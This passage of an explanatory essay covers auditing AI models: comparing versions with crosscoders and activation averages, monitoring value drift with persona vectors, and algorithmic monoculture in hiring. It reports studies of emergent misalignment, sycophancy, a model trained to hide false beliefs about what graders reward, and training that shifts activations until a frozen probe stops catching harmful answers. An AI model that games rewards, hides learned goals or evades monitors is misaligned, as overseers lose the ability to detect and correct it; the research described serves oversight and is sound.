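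Companies also replace one model with another of a different design, sometimes from a different developer. A crosscoder can compare such models because its decoders can differ in size. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares small models of two designs, one of which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size. They divided the features in advance into a shared group and a group for each model, and fixed the directions of each model's own features at zero in the other model. In an ordinary crosscoder, these directions never quite reach zero. Even the 500 most Llama-specific features had on average 11% of their length in Qwen.

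One feature found only in Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features like these. They did not expect the feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material that they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when they compared it with a Chinese model from DeepSeek. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

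These discoveries took a lot of sorting, because most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers first picked out features whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning, then tested those. So the crosscoder can find differences without being told what to look for, but somebody still has to recognise which ones matter. A feature for Communist Party propaganda is easy to spot in a list, but one for offering customers another product might sound like good service. When the researchers trained the crosscoder three times from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one twice. On simulated data, where they knew the right answers, their design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They think this is the right trade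 for a safety audit, since people can only check the features that the crosscoder finds.

### A simpler method and its easy test

Another way to compare two versions, which takes much less compute, is to subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average the differences. If three unrelated texts give differences of (0.2, 1.0), (−0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.1), the average is (0, 1). Averaging cancels out what depends on the particular text and leaves what the new version adds to every text.

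Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They averaged the activation differences over the opening words of 10,000 web texts, then translated the average into words or added it to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the translated words were about cooking, and adding the average made the model answer a request for a joke with a baking manual. An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences did so for 39%. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder did about as well as the best published results for this method on most tasks, but worse on the cat-loving model.

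The traces are so clear because of how researchers make model organisms. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by carrying a constant internal signal for cakes, whatever the text. When the researchers removed this signal, the models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The signal was a kind of overfitting. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 cake documents made it much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training topic. Broad training, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

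A real update to a commercial model has much more in common with that broad training than with 40,000 documents about cakes. Detection rates from model organisms, including the Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten, are therefore likely to be too optimistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools could find the quirk still varied greatly. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's normal training, and harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model. They didn't test crosscoders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear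 whether tools that help with implanted behaviours would help with natural ones.

Crosscoders still have an advantage over averages. In the Gemma comparison, which involved broad chat training, Minder and colleagues found clear features, including one for users stating something false and several for refusing requests. These features are active only on certain texts, so averaging over unrelated texts would tend to hide them.

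But people may not need activations to find a change they didn't expect. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used only the scores that each version gives to possible next words, and counted which words' scores fine-tuning had raised most often across about a thousand ordinary texts. This worked better than averaging activations for every mixture of training data they tried. They also applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and then to hide those beliefs. The words pointed to at least a third of the beliefs, which is close to finding a learned proxy without looking inside the model. Kocher and colleagues consider existing crosscoder methods too expensive to be practical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler approach,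 where a language model reads many pairs of answers from two versions and summarises how they differ. It matched a method based on sparse autoencoders in many respects and found more general differences in behaviour. Much of the benefit seems to come from having an earlier version to compare with, and only part of it from reading activations.

### When a difference is a change in disposition

A new feature is weak evidence of a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Qwen's Communist Party feature shows only that Llama has no matching direction, and Llama may still have the concept. Barez and colleagues advise treating features found in only one model as hypotheses, because existing methods can't tell a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that merely changed direction.

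Before the bank's auditors conclude that its new model is more inclined to push products, they should be able to show that:

1. the feature appears again when they retrain the crosscoder from other random starting points, and passes the latent scaling test;
2. it doesn't appear when they compare two versions that differ only in some harmless way;
3. the new version behaves differently from the old one on the same ordinary inputs, including kinds of input that nobody used to find the feature;
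4. changing the feature changes the behaviour, and changing something else by the same amount doesn't.

The last requirement is the causal test. The auditors could give both versions the same 1,000 complaints and count how many replies try to sell something. With invented numbers:

| Model | Replies that offer another product |
|---|---|
| Old version | 10% |
| Old version with the feature added | 28% |
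| New version | 30% |
| New version with the feature removed | 12% |
| New version with an unrelated direction removed | 30% |

Removing the feature eliminates 18 of the 20 percentage points by which the versions differ, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 complaints. Adding the feature to the old version provides weaker evidence, because a strong enough signal about products could make almost any model talk about them. It shows that the old version could behave this way, but only the removal shows that the new version's behaviour depends on the feature. An unrelated direction chosen at random might affect nothing the model uses, so in their study of averages Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between the model's activations at two random points in ordinary chats.

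Even a result this clear wouldn't explain how the model decides to offer a product. Barez and colleagues warn that changing one direction can affect several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. The auditors would have to repeat the test on loan enquiries and closed accounts before calling the change general. If removing the feature had lowered the figure only to 25%, three quarters of the change would still be unexplained.

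## Whether comparing versions would reveal slow drift in values

The bank's auditors had an easy case, because the model changed a lot in one update. Suppose instead that the share of its replies to complaints that offered another product rose from 10% to 30% over twenty releases, one percentage point at a time. This would be value drift, a cumulative change in what successive versions of a model tend to favour. At each release, the auditors give the new version 1,000 complaints and raise an alarm if the share of replies with a sales offer is at least five points above the share they are comparing it with. They can't set the threshold much lower, because chance alone often moves the measured difference by two points.

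| Release | Replies that offer a product | Change since the last release | Change since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5 | 15% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 8 | 18% | 1 point | 8 points |
| 20 | 30% | 1 point | 20 points |

Auditors who compare each version with the previous one have about a 75% chance of getting no alarm in all twenty releases. If they compare each version with the original, they will probably get an alarm around the fifth release, and almost certainly by the eighth.

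A crosscoder can miss the change in the same way. Suppose the product-offer feature exists from the start and its direction gets 5% longer at each release. Comparing neighbouring versions gives Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.05/1.05) ≈ 0.52, so the feature always counts as shared. If each release is compared with the original instead, the feature stops counting as shared at the fifth release. By the twentieth, its direction is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times its original length, and Δ is about 0.81.

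Comparing neighbouring versions still leaves fewer differences to sort through and makes it easier to work out which piece of training caused each one. Auditors who record the measured shares can also add up the changes later, because all the shares are on one scale. Crosscoder results can't be added up this way, since each new crosscoder learns its own list of features. Comparing with the original version catches slow changes, but it requires keeping the original in working order, and after twenty releases the differences will include every deliberate improvement.

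### Following a trait from the inside

Auditors could also choose a trait in advance and measure it in every version. Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, partly for this purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, researchers prompt a model to be sycophantic in some conversations and to avoid sycophancy in others. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction, as it did for the concept vectors of Beigi and colleagues. Auditors can then run a fixed set of prompts through every checkpoint and measure how far its activations have moved along that direction.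 According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole process can start from a plain description of the trait.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares versions of a model without choosing a trait to look for in advance. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The team ran 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 2.1 million features, and ranked the features by how much they had increased. They then strengthened the top 1,000 one at a time in the original model to see which made it misbehave. A "toxic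 persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

The most important result for slow drift came from mixing good and bad training examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, while the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for computer code. The bank's auditors need an internal measurement like this one, which detected a change too small for the behavioural test to show.

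The behavioural test was not very sensitive, though. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that researchers need about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. A much larger set of questions might have caught the change too. Wang and colleagues also caution that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and that they compared models across only a brief fine-tune. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies their comparison to four open models, so the method doesn't depend on access to OpenAI's models.

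In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed reference more directly. They built seven directions from the starting model, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and kept them fixed. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction. A simple model turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misbehaviour. On training data it had not seen, this monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

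The monitor was accurate but seldom early. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It also had trouble with two conditions that a long series of releases would create:

- Harmless changes built up. In long runs on ordinary instructions, a monitor that used only the distance moved along the main direction of change wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Taking the length of training into account, and calibrating on another long harmless run, reduced this to under 3%.
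- Some runs started from a model that was already misaligned. The monitor, calibrated on runs from a healthy model, never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it didn't make it reliable.

The second problem should concern any company that resets its monitor at every release. By release ten, the version the bank used as its "healthy" starting point would already be offering products in a fifth of its replies to complaints.

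### When reference directions wear out

A direction built from the first version may not mean the same thing in the twentieth. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its checkpoints. Neighbouring vectors were very similar, but the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Small turns can add up to a difference this large. For example, after twenty turns of 3.6° in the same plane, each neighbouring pair would have a similarity of 0.998, but the first and last vectors would be 72° apart, with a similarity of only 0.31.

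When the researchers added vectors from early checkpoints to the finished model's activations, the model still became more evil or more sycophantic. But those vectors would measure drift poorly. If a model moved 10 units along the current direction, a measurement along the old one would show only about 3, and it could level off while the model kept drifting.

A probe made for one version of a model can lose little accuracy on the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. The old probe still ranked requests almost as well as before. Its score changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody tested the probe on twenty successors in a row. An old probe can also fail in only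 part of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that after post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, probes still worked where the model read a text but often less well where it was about to answer.

Auditors could rebuild the direction from the same prompts for every version, but then they couldn't be sure whether a changed reading came from a change in the model's tendency or in how it represents the trait. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activations by their relation to a fixed set of anchor texts. Probes built this way withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. None of this helps much if developers train the model against the reference itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen probe shifted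 the models' activations until the probe no longer caught harmful answers.

If the new version has a different design, the old direction may not even have the right number of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated persona vectors from Llama to Qwen by finding the shared crosscoder features closest to each vector in Llama and combining the matching directions in Qwen. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original had in Llama. But each translation would add some error.

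### What released versions show

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of turning directions, and outsiders can run them on models whose internals they can't see. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three successive versions of four open models. Scores changed by an average of 8 points per release, against about 2 expected from chance, and nearly half the changes were for the worse. Qwen's score for recognising toxic statements fell from 71.3 to 66.0 and then to 61.7. Neither drop is unusual for a new release, but they total nearly 10 points.

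Fan and colleagues can't say what caused these changes, since the versions differed in their training data and sometimes in size. Four of the five tests were also modified or simplified. They recommend attaching a date and an exact version to every published score and rerunning the tests at each release.

Their average of 8 points is also much larger than the bank's drift of one point per release, so changes of that size would hide the drift. How well they hid it would depend on whether each change persists. If scores vary around a stable level, an average change of 8 points implies a scatter of about 7 points, and a trend of one point per release would stand out reliably after about 17 versions. If each change instead persists and the next adds to it, random changes alone would move a score about 8 × √20 ≈ 36 points over twenty releases, and a drift of 20 points would look ordinary. Three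 versions of each model are too few to tell which is true.

Other studies have covered closed products and moral questions. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Naser that compared moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan also describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test, so outsiders can't assume they know when a new version has arrived. *Value Drifts* (2025) makes finer comparisons, between checkpoints. It estimates how likely a model is to take each possible stance on a topic such as immigration, then subtracts one checkpoint's estimate from another's.

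Kaplan measured how small a change such tests can detect. He asked each model the same questions twice to see how much its answers varied when nothing had changed. With 180 questions about whether a model would take more resources or influence than its task needed, he could reliably detect changes of about 3 points in one model and 6 to 11 points in noisier ones. Moving an unchanged model to a different server could shift its score by up to 3 points, more than the bank's drift at one release.

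Kaplan also compared models' behaviour with readings along the seven internal directions from Nghiem and colleagues. The readings were sensitive, but harmless training moved them easily too. Training a model on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift from harmful advice, although the correct advice did not make the model behave in a more power-seeking way. Kaplan could separate the two effects because he had trained matching models on good and bad answers to the same questions, but a commercial release has no matching harmless model to compare it with.

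### Three sources of drift

The bank's service could come to push more products through training, through the bank's choice of which versions to release, or through its decisions about how to use them.

Suppose training has no tendency to make the model pushier. For each release, the bank trains five candidates, whose shares of sales offers vary randomly around the previous version's share with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The bank releases the candidate that sells the most, which is always the one that makes the most offers. The highest share among the five is on average 1.16 points above the previous version's, so twenty releases would raise the share by about 23 points. This would happen even if nobody wanted a pushy model or knew that the candidates differed in this way.

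Comparing the released versions would show that they became pushier, but not whether the cause was training or the bank's selection among candidates. To find out, auditors would also need the candidates the bank discarded. If the average candidate is no pushier than the previous released version, selection is causing the rise, and changing the training data won't stop it.

In the third case the weights never change. The bank might move the model from answering complaints to advising on loans, or let it contact customers without being asked. Even a change of settings can matter, and a company might switch off a model's reasoning simply to save money. After Kaplan fine-tuned a model on data that was three-quarters harmful, it gave the acceptable answer to about 95% of his questions about resources and influence when it reasoned first, but to about 57% when it didn't.

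| Source of drift | What comparing internals shows | What else auditors need |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes the model | The change itself, if the reference still works | The training data, to find the cause |
| The firm selects versions with a trait | A trend across releases, but not its cause | The discarded candidates and the reasons for each choice |
| The same model gets new uses | Nothing, because the models are identical | Records of tasks, settings and permissions |

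The third kind of drift is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because institutions can hand over more and more decisions without replacing the model.

### Which changes count as drift?

None of these methods can show whether a change is bad. If a model becomes more willing to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about software, its refusal rate falls, and most people would call that an improvement. But the rate could also fall because the model is answering dangerous questions. Kaplan had to decide which answers counted as aligned, and tried to include only questions where no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right one. That is sensible for testing an instrument, but it excludes most political and commercial questions. People would disagree about whether weakening Qwen's Communist Party feature, or Llama's feature for American superiority, was drift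 or correction.

The bank's managers and its customers may likewise disagree about a model that offers more products. For a closed model, the company mostly decides, because it picks the tests, the reference version and the candidate to release. A fairer procedure would also ask the people affected and show them the whole change from the original. Customers who would accept each one-point step might still reject all twenty together. Recording some of their judgements at the start would also help, since people who have used the model for years may have come to expect sales talk. But the first version shouldn't be the permanent standard, because it may have been wrong and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

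### A data set that could settle it

Developers of open models such as OLMo-3 already publish checkpoints from within a training run. To find out whether slow drift is detectable in practice, researchers would need something similar for released products. It would cover several families of models, with at least 20 versions of each, and include:

- the weights of every version, including updates released under an unchanged name, or supervised access to them;
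- the discarded candidates, and some versions retrained with only the random starting point changed, to show how much readings vary by accident;
- every version's raw answers and activations on the same prompts, along with secret questions and fresh examples from real use;
- records of what each version was used for, with which settings and permissions;
- judgements from the people affected, collected at the start and again at each release.

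Researchers should keep the raw answers because the model that judges them will become obsolete, and a later judge would have to score the old answers again. Even then, they wouldn't know the true drift in a commercial series, so if they found no drift, they couldn't tell whether the model was stable or they had missed a trend. They should also build their own series, moving a trait by one point per release in half of them and leaving it alone in the other half. The training data should be broad, like a real update's, because narrow training would make the test too easy, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed.

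Analysts who didn't know which series were drifting would then try to identify them, some using only the models' behaviour and others using their internals as well. If the analysts with access to internals did no better, auditors could spend their money on asking the models more questions. If those analysts found the drift several releases sooner, companies would have a strong reason to keep their old models and let auditors look inside them.

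## When many institutions depend on the same few models

Suppose auditors find that the bank's model treats complaints as sales opportunities, and that a thousand other banks use the same model. They have then learned something about all those banks. If a team needs three months to examine one model, it would need 250 years to examine a thousand different ones. Because these banks share a model, three months would be enough, and the developer could send them all the same repair.

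Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on the same model or closely similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. We are most likely to learn about an entire industry from interpreting a single model when the industry is a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and remove. If every firm uses one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets hired, whereas with many algorithms the result also depends on how the rankings combine and which firm hires first.

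This argument applies only when the harm comes from a flaw in the shared model. Monoculture can also do harm when the model has no particular flaw.

### Two firms and one better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can both be worse off if they adopt the same screening algorithm, even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. In the paper's model, the firms choose in random order, and each hires one person, the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

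Imagine three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own judgement puts them in the right order 38% of the time, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The algorithm gets the order right 41% of the time, and each wrong pair makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely. The average values are:

| Who uses the algorithm | First hire | Second hire | Average per firm |
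|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 7.14 | 5.27 | 6.21 |
| Both firms | 7.36 | 5.00 | 6.18 |

The algorithm improves the first hire by 0.22 but makes the second worse by 0.27. Suppose it ranks the candidates Ben, Cal, Ana. If both firms use this ranking, they hire Ben and Cal, and neither hires Ana, the best candidate. If the second firm forms its own opinion, it prefers Ana to Cal 76% of the time.

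Neither firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm, because each does better with it whether or not its rival uses it. If the rival doesn't use it, a firm averages 6.38 with the algorithm and 6.21 without it. If the rival does, the firm averages 6.18 with it and 6.14 without it.

The loss here is only about half a percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm got the order right 42% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Their proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors don't meet these conditions, and in one of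 them sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

Still, the result shows that harm can arise even when no part is harmful, which is one of the points on which the two views disagree. An auditor who examined this algorithm would correctly report that it was better than what it replaced. The second firm would benefit from knowing which candidates the algorithm tends to misjudge, but the auditor would find the same errors whether one firm or both used it.

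### One applicant and many employers

Monoculture can also harm the people being judged. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision maker they deal with. They measure it for individuals as

homogenisation = share of people whom everyone rejects / product of the separate rejection rates

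Suppose three employers each reject 10% of the same 10,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the applicants, or 10 people, and the measure is 1. If they use the same model with the same criteria, they all reject the same 1,000 people, and the measure is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. Each employer rejects 1,000 people in both cases, so you couldn't distinguish the two cases by auditing any one employer.

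Real decisions fall somewhere in between. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models recommended for or against them based on how they played. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, so if the recommendations were independent, the share would be roughly 0.418¹⁰, or 0.02%, though it would be higher for people who applied for more selective positions. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

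One cause was that 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Another was that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at two employers even if they used different models. An investigator could learn about this reuse from pymetrics's procedures but not from a model's weights.

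Hedden and Raghavan object that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however firms choose. Monoculture changes who those people are, but it isn't clear that it makes any particular group more likely to be excluded. This objection works well for hiring but less well for loans or fraud accusations, since banks don't have a fixed number of loans and an agency can accuse as many families as its model flags.

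### How alike are current models?

Institutions that buy models from different companies can still form a monoculture if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On a second, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

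Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank real résumés for the same job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent.

Averages over pairs of models can understate how often many models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them. A standard statistical model based on pairwise failures predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of that. An institution that asks several models for a second opinion may therefore get much less protection than it expects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time,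 while the best single model was right 91%.

A simple formula shows how little extra information similar models provide. If the errors of N estimates have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on estimation questions, so 30 estimates are worth only

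30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59) ≈ 1.7

How similar two models are also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, although most of the other models it tested were very similar to one another. So no single number can measure how much protection a bank gets from using a different supplier than its rivals.

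Similarity is harder to measure when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight models.

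Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even two metaphors with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of about 0.7. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a smaller effect remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers for comparison.

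Training base models to be assistants seems to make their decisions more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented applicants, before and after this training. The share of applicants shut out across the models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The trained versions were better at choosing applicants whose skills fitted the job, which explains much of their agreement. They were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a change seen in eight of the ten models. A probe might find age bias in any one of these models, but someone would have to compare the models' decisions to learn that the same people lose out everywhere.

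### Are they alike inside?

Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. If models that make the same mistakes also work in similar ways, auditors could use a flaw found in one to decide where to look in another, and one analysis might cover several companies' products.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that more capable models converge on a shared way of representing the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming. Other researchers think much of the apparent convergence comes from how people measure similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance. After the correction, larger models still agreed more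 about which examples are nearest neighbours, but the trend toward greater overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed the trend.

A high similarity score can also mean very little. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The trained models were similar mainly in the stages that process the input, and not in those that turn it into a decision. If this holds generally, two banks' models might represent a complaint in similar ways but differ in how they reach a decision about it, which is what the auditors care about.

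Researchers have had some success moving features between models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained small adapters that translate each model's activations into a common format, then trained one sparse autoencoder on four models together. The autoencoder used 32 features at a time, and when two models read the same text, about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was just as large for a fifth model that was not used to train the autoencoder. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) used adapters to carry features from small models into a larger one, which could then describe them in words. The larger model described the smallest model's features better than the smallest model could, but it had no such advantage over a medium-sized model in describing that model's features.

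Features transfer more easily within a family of models than between families. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that directions that improved one model's mathematics usually kept some of their effect in its base or fine-tuned relatives. Transfer between families can also work, as when Jiralerspong and Bricken's translated sycophancy vector, described earlier, made Qwen flatter users. These results suggest that auditors could use a feature from one company's model as a starting point for auditing another's. They would still need access to the second model's activations, and would have to rerun the causal test, because a shared concept may not affect both models' decisions in the same way.

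### What the shared weights leave out

Firms that use the same model can still get different behaviour from it. One bank might instruct it never to sell to a customer with an open complaint, while another might reward branches for the sales it makes. A third might give it no access to the product list, in which case the feature that worried the auditors would have no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write like a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety in their answers, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that coding assistants appear to have standardised the style of people's code on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, but not their approach to the problems.

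Fine-tuning also affects whether systems fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built on one shared model to do this more often than systems trained separately, but for images they did it less often. For text, the systems failed the same groups most often when developers left the shared model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Changing 0.08% of the weights reduced these shared failures about as much as changing all of them. So two firms' versions can share 99.9% of their weights and still differ in whom they fail.

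The weights are also identical whether one bank has adopted the model or a thousand have, though the harm to a rejected borrower is very different. To learn who uses the model and how, auditors need the developer's customer list and each customer's settings. They would need still more information to understand harms that arise when copies of a model interact, or when competing sellers use the same pricing software.

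People can also measure shared errors without looking inside any model. Kim and colleagues used answers that the two leaderboards had already collected, and want leaderboards to track correlations between models' errors routinely. A regulator could do something similar by sending the same test applications to every lender.

Looking inside the shared model could still reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it can when auditors compare versions of a model. If a behavioural test finds a group of people that every lender rejects, studying the model the lenders share could help explain why.

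### How much would one analysis cover?

An experiment could put a number on it. Suppose three employers use adapted versions of one model, and researchers assemble 10,000 applicants whom independent assessors consider suitable. Each employer's system rejects 10% of them, and 400 people are rejected by all three, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Auditors who have studied only the original model then name the features they think are responsible. Researchers suppress those features in all three versions, adjust the cut-offs so that each employer still rejects 10%, and run the applications again. If the number rejected by all three falls to 160, the analysis accounts for

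(400 − 160) / (400 − 10) ≈ 62%

of the excess. The rest might come from the employers' own fine-tuning and instructions, or from records they share, like the stored game results at pymetrics.

As in the causal test for the bank's model, suppressing unrelated features should have much less effect. A second team should try to repair the model using only its behaviour. If that team also removed 62% of the excess, examining the model's internals would have added nothing in this case. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with employers who use different companies' models, translating the features from one model to the next, to measure how much of the benefit transfers.

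To extend the figure to a whole industry, regulators would need a register of which model versions make which decisions, and for how many people. If the shared model accounted for half of the industry's excess rejections, the auditors' work would cover about 31% of them. Researchers would also need records that follow the same applicants from one employer to another, which companies rarely provide. The pymetrics study shows that researchers can get such records. The company handed over four years of data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

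## How simple pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Customers can pay too much even when two sellers use pricing programs that share no code, data or supplier. Pricing is therefore a good test of whether AI systems can together cause harm that nobody built or told any of them to cause. Each program makes money for its owner, as intended, but at customers' expense. Economists can also measure the harm by calculating what prices would have been under competition, whereas the harm in most stories about a gradual loss of control is hard to measure.

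### Competitive and monopoly prices

Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, use a market simple enough to work out by hand. Two firms sell similar products that cost 2 per unit to make. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells

1,400 − 200p + 100r

units. The table shows what each firm earns per period at different prices.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
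|---|---|---|
| Both charge 6 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Both charge 7 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Both charge 8 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
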